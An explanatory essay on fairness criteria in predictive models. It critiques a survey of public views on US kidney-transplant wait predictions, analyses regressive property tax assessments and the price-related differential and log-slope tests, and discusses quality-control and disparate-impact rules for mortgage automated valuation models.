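A transplant surgeon offered a kidney has to decide whether to accept it or wait for a better one. Since January 2023, the United Network for Organ Sharing, which helps run the US transplant system, has provided surgeons with predictions of how long the patient would wait for another offer of a high-quality kidney and how likely the patient is to die before then.

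*Fairness Perceptions in Regression-based Predictive Models* reports a survey of whether members of the public thought these predictions were fair. The researchers recruited 85 people online in December 2023 and kept the 83 who passed attention checks. Each participant saw 10 donors, each with 10 possible recipients, and was shown the recipients' characteristics, the predictions and the surgeon's decision. Participants rated how fairly the tool treated older and younger, female and male, and Black and other recipients, on a scale from 1 (completely unfair) to 7 (completely fair).

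The researchers assumed that each person judges fairness by a weighted combination of independence, separation and sufficiency, then found the weights that best explained the participants' ratings. They did not ask participants to choose between the three criteria. Equal weights would be 0.33 each.

| Comparison | Independence | Separation | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
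| Race | 0.14 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Age | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.34 |

They report a strong preference for separation and sufficiency, and conclude that the public considers the tool fair by sex and race but unfair by age. The weights for race favour those two criteria, but the weights for the other attributes are close to equal. When they simulated a population split evenly between the three criteria, the criterion estimated to be the favourite changed from run to run.

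A random sample of 83 people gives a margin of error of about 11 percentage points on a simple yes/no question. That is enough to detect a large majority, but not to reliably separate a weight of 0.29 from one of 0.31. The participants also weren't a random sample, since 65 percent were 40 or under and only 6 percent were over 60. Everyone rated the same 10 donors, a limitation that more participants would not fix. With only one or two transplants per donor, a participant could rarely compare two groups among the patients who received a kidney.

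The statistical model adds further doubt. For each donor, it rescales the three unfairness scores so that the largest becomes 0 and the smallest becomes 1. Scores of 0.01, 0.09 and 0.30 therefore give the same result as scores a hundred times as large. A higher result is supposed to mean less fair, and applying the printed formula to the paper's overall scores and weights gives 0.61 for sex and 0.40 for age. This makes the predictions less fair by sex than by age, the reverse of the paper's conclusion, so either the formula contains a misprint or the model doesn't measure what it should.

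The study's "separation" and "sufficiency" also differ from the usual criteria because they use the surgeon's yes/no decision in place of the true outcome. Surgeons see the predictions before deciding, so if they followed a biased prediction closely, their decisions would make the bias look justified.

Sufficiency with respect to patients' actual outcomes fits the harm better. Suppose that when the tool predicts a six-month wait, patients in one group wait six months on average and patients in the other wait twelve. Surgeons will refuse too many kidneys for the second group. Checking this is difficult because once a patient accepts a kidney, no one can observe how long the next offer would have taken.

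Requiring predictions to be independent of age would mislead surgeons, since older patients face a higher risk of dying while they wait. The researchers accept this difference and recommend explaining it to the public. Still, an accurate prediction may describe an unfair system. Only 0.7 percent of Black patients receive a fully matched kidney, compared with 8.1 percent of white patients, and this contributes to longer waits for Black patients. Changing the predictions would only hide that difference from surgeons. Reducing it would require changing how the system finds and allocates kidneys.

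### Who pays too much property tax?

Property tax is supposed to be proportional to a home's market value. But US assessors tend to value cheap homes too high and expensive homes too low, so owners of cheap homes pay a larger share of their home's value in tax. Economists call such a tax regressive. Non-white Americans are more likely to own lower-valued homes, so they bear more of the excess tax.

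The choice of error measure determines which owners appear worst treated. Suppose a district has three neighbourhoods with equal numbers of homes.

| Neighbourhood | Sale price | Assessed value | Average dollar error | Average percentage error | Average signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | $100,000 | All $110,000 | $10,000 | 10% | +10% |
| Centre | $200,000 | Half $160,000, half $240,000 | $40,000 | 20% | 0% |
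| South | $500,000 | All $450,000 | $50,000 | 10% | −10% |

South has the largest dollar error, Centre has the largest percentage error, and only North has assessments that are too high on average. To raise 1 percent of total market value, the district has to charge 1.053 percent of assessed value. Owners in North then pay $1,158 instead of $1,000, and those in South pay $4,737 instead of $5,000. In Centre, half the owners pay $1,684 and half pay $2,526, instead of $2,000 each.

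Signed percentage error is the closest measure of the harm, but it must be measured relative to the district's overall assessment level. If every assessment were 20 percent too low, the district could raise the tax rate and leave every bill unchanged. The spread of errors within each neighbourhood also matters, because a homeowner, unlike an insurer, cannot average out errors over many cases. Dollar error is misleading. Demographic parity would make the tax more regressive, because it would assess two groups' homes at the same average even if one group's were worth $200,000 on average and the other's $400,000.

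Assessors often use the price-related differential (PRD), which is the average ratio of assessed value to sale price divided by the ratio of total assessed value to total sale price. A PRD above 1.03 counts as regressive. In the example, it is 1.00 / 0.95 = 1.05. But the PRD compares cheap homes with expensive ones and can miss other disparities. If two neighbourhoods had identical prices but one was assessed 10 percent too high and the other 10 percent too low, the PRD would be exactly 1, even if their residents were of different races.

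Smith, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent*, studied 26 million home sales from 2018 to 2023, covering about 95 percent of US counties. They blame regressivity mainly on weak data and models, though corruption and legal caps on increases also contribute. Buyers tour a home before they make an offer, while most assessors have only basic records. Suppose two homes have identical records, but one has been renovated and sells for $180,000 while the other sells for $120,000. The best prediction for both is $150,000, which is 17 percent too low for the renovated home and 25 percent too high for the other. The resulting PRD of 1.04 fails the test, even though the records allow no better prediction.

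Smith and colleagues also measure regressivity by the slope when the logarithm of the assessment ratio is regressed on the logarithm of the sale price. A negative slope means a regressive tax. If a is the log assessment and s is the log sale price, the slope equals

[Var(a) − Var(s) − Var(a − s)] / [2 · Var(s)]

For the best possible prediction of s from the records, the slope simplifies to −(1 − R²). With an R² of 0.8, the slope is −0.2, so a home that sells for 10 percent more has an assessment ratio about 2 percent lower.

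This helps to explain their main finding, that fairness and accuracy usually improve together. When they trained models for each county, adding property features improved accuracy in most cases, and fairness improved in more than 99 percent of those cases. For a well-fitted model, any rise in R² moves the slope towards zero, so the agreement is partly arithmetic. The finding is still useful because it shows that ordinary improvements in data can achieve both. Smith and colleagues estimate that adding public Census data about neighbourhoods would significantly improve both fairness and accuracy in hundreds of counties.

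An assessor who has made the best use of the available data still faces a tradeoff between accuracy and the slope test. If the predictions have an R² of 0.8, the assessor could bring the slope to zero by increasing the differences between predicted log prices by a quarter, but this would raise their MSE by 25 percent. The choice resembles the conflict between sufficiency and separation, because the best prediction is right on average among homes with the same assessment, whereas the slope test compares homes by their sale price.

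Sale prices are also an imperfect measure of market value. If an assessor knew every home's true value but bargaining accounted for 5 percent of the variance in log prices, the slope would still be −0.05. A small negative slope is therefore weak evidence that an assessor has done anything wrong.

Some people would resist the remedies. Seventeen states cap annual increases in assessments to protect owners from sudden tax rises, even though this shifts the tax towards homes whose values have grown slowly. Homeowners might also object to the use of Census data such as their neighbours' income, education and marital status. In a 2019 survey of assessors' offices, only 16 percent used regression-based valuation. The most common reason for not using it was that they believed existing methods worked at least as well, which Smith and colleagues say the evidence contradicts.

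### The same valuation in a mortgage

Mortgage lenders use automated valuation models to estimate what a home is worth as security for a loan. A valuation that is 10 percent too low would reduce a homeowner's tax bill but could prevent the same person from refinancing. One that is too high could help an owner borrow more but lead a buyer to overpay. Lenders therefore need to check whether valuations in each neighbourhood are too high or too low, as well as by how much. A judgement about whether a model is fair for setting taxes may not hold for lending.

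Since October 1, 2025, a US rule has required mortgage lenders and issuers of mortgage-backed securities to have quality controls when using these models to value a borrower's main home. The rule, *Quality Control Standards for Automated Valuation Models* (2024), does not cover tax assessments. The controls must ensure confidence in the estimates, protect against data manipulation, seek to avoid conflicts of interest, require random testing and comply with nondiscrimination laws. Congress specified the first four requirements, and regulators added the fifth (FDIC, 2023). Banks can decide how to structure their controls (ABA Banking Journal, 2024), so a bank that tests only dollar errors could overlook a large percentage error in a cheap neighbourhood.

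The nondiscrimination requirement became narrower in 2026. From July 21, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed disparate impact from its main rule on credit discrimination (Cooley, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*). A policy has a disparate impact if it looks neutral but disproportionately harms a protected group, whether or not anyone intended the harm. Disparate impact claims remain possible under the Fair Housing Act (LexBlog, *CFPB Finalizes Regulation B Subpart A Rule Largely as Proposed*, 2026). In January 2026, the US housing department proposed withdrawing its own regulations on these claims, which would leave courts to decide when they are valid without that guidance (Lehman, *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice*, 2026). Evidence that a model undervalues homes in Black neighbourhoods could still support a housing discrimination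 claim, but under the credit rule it would matter only as evidence of intent.
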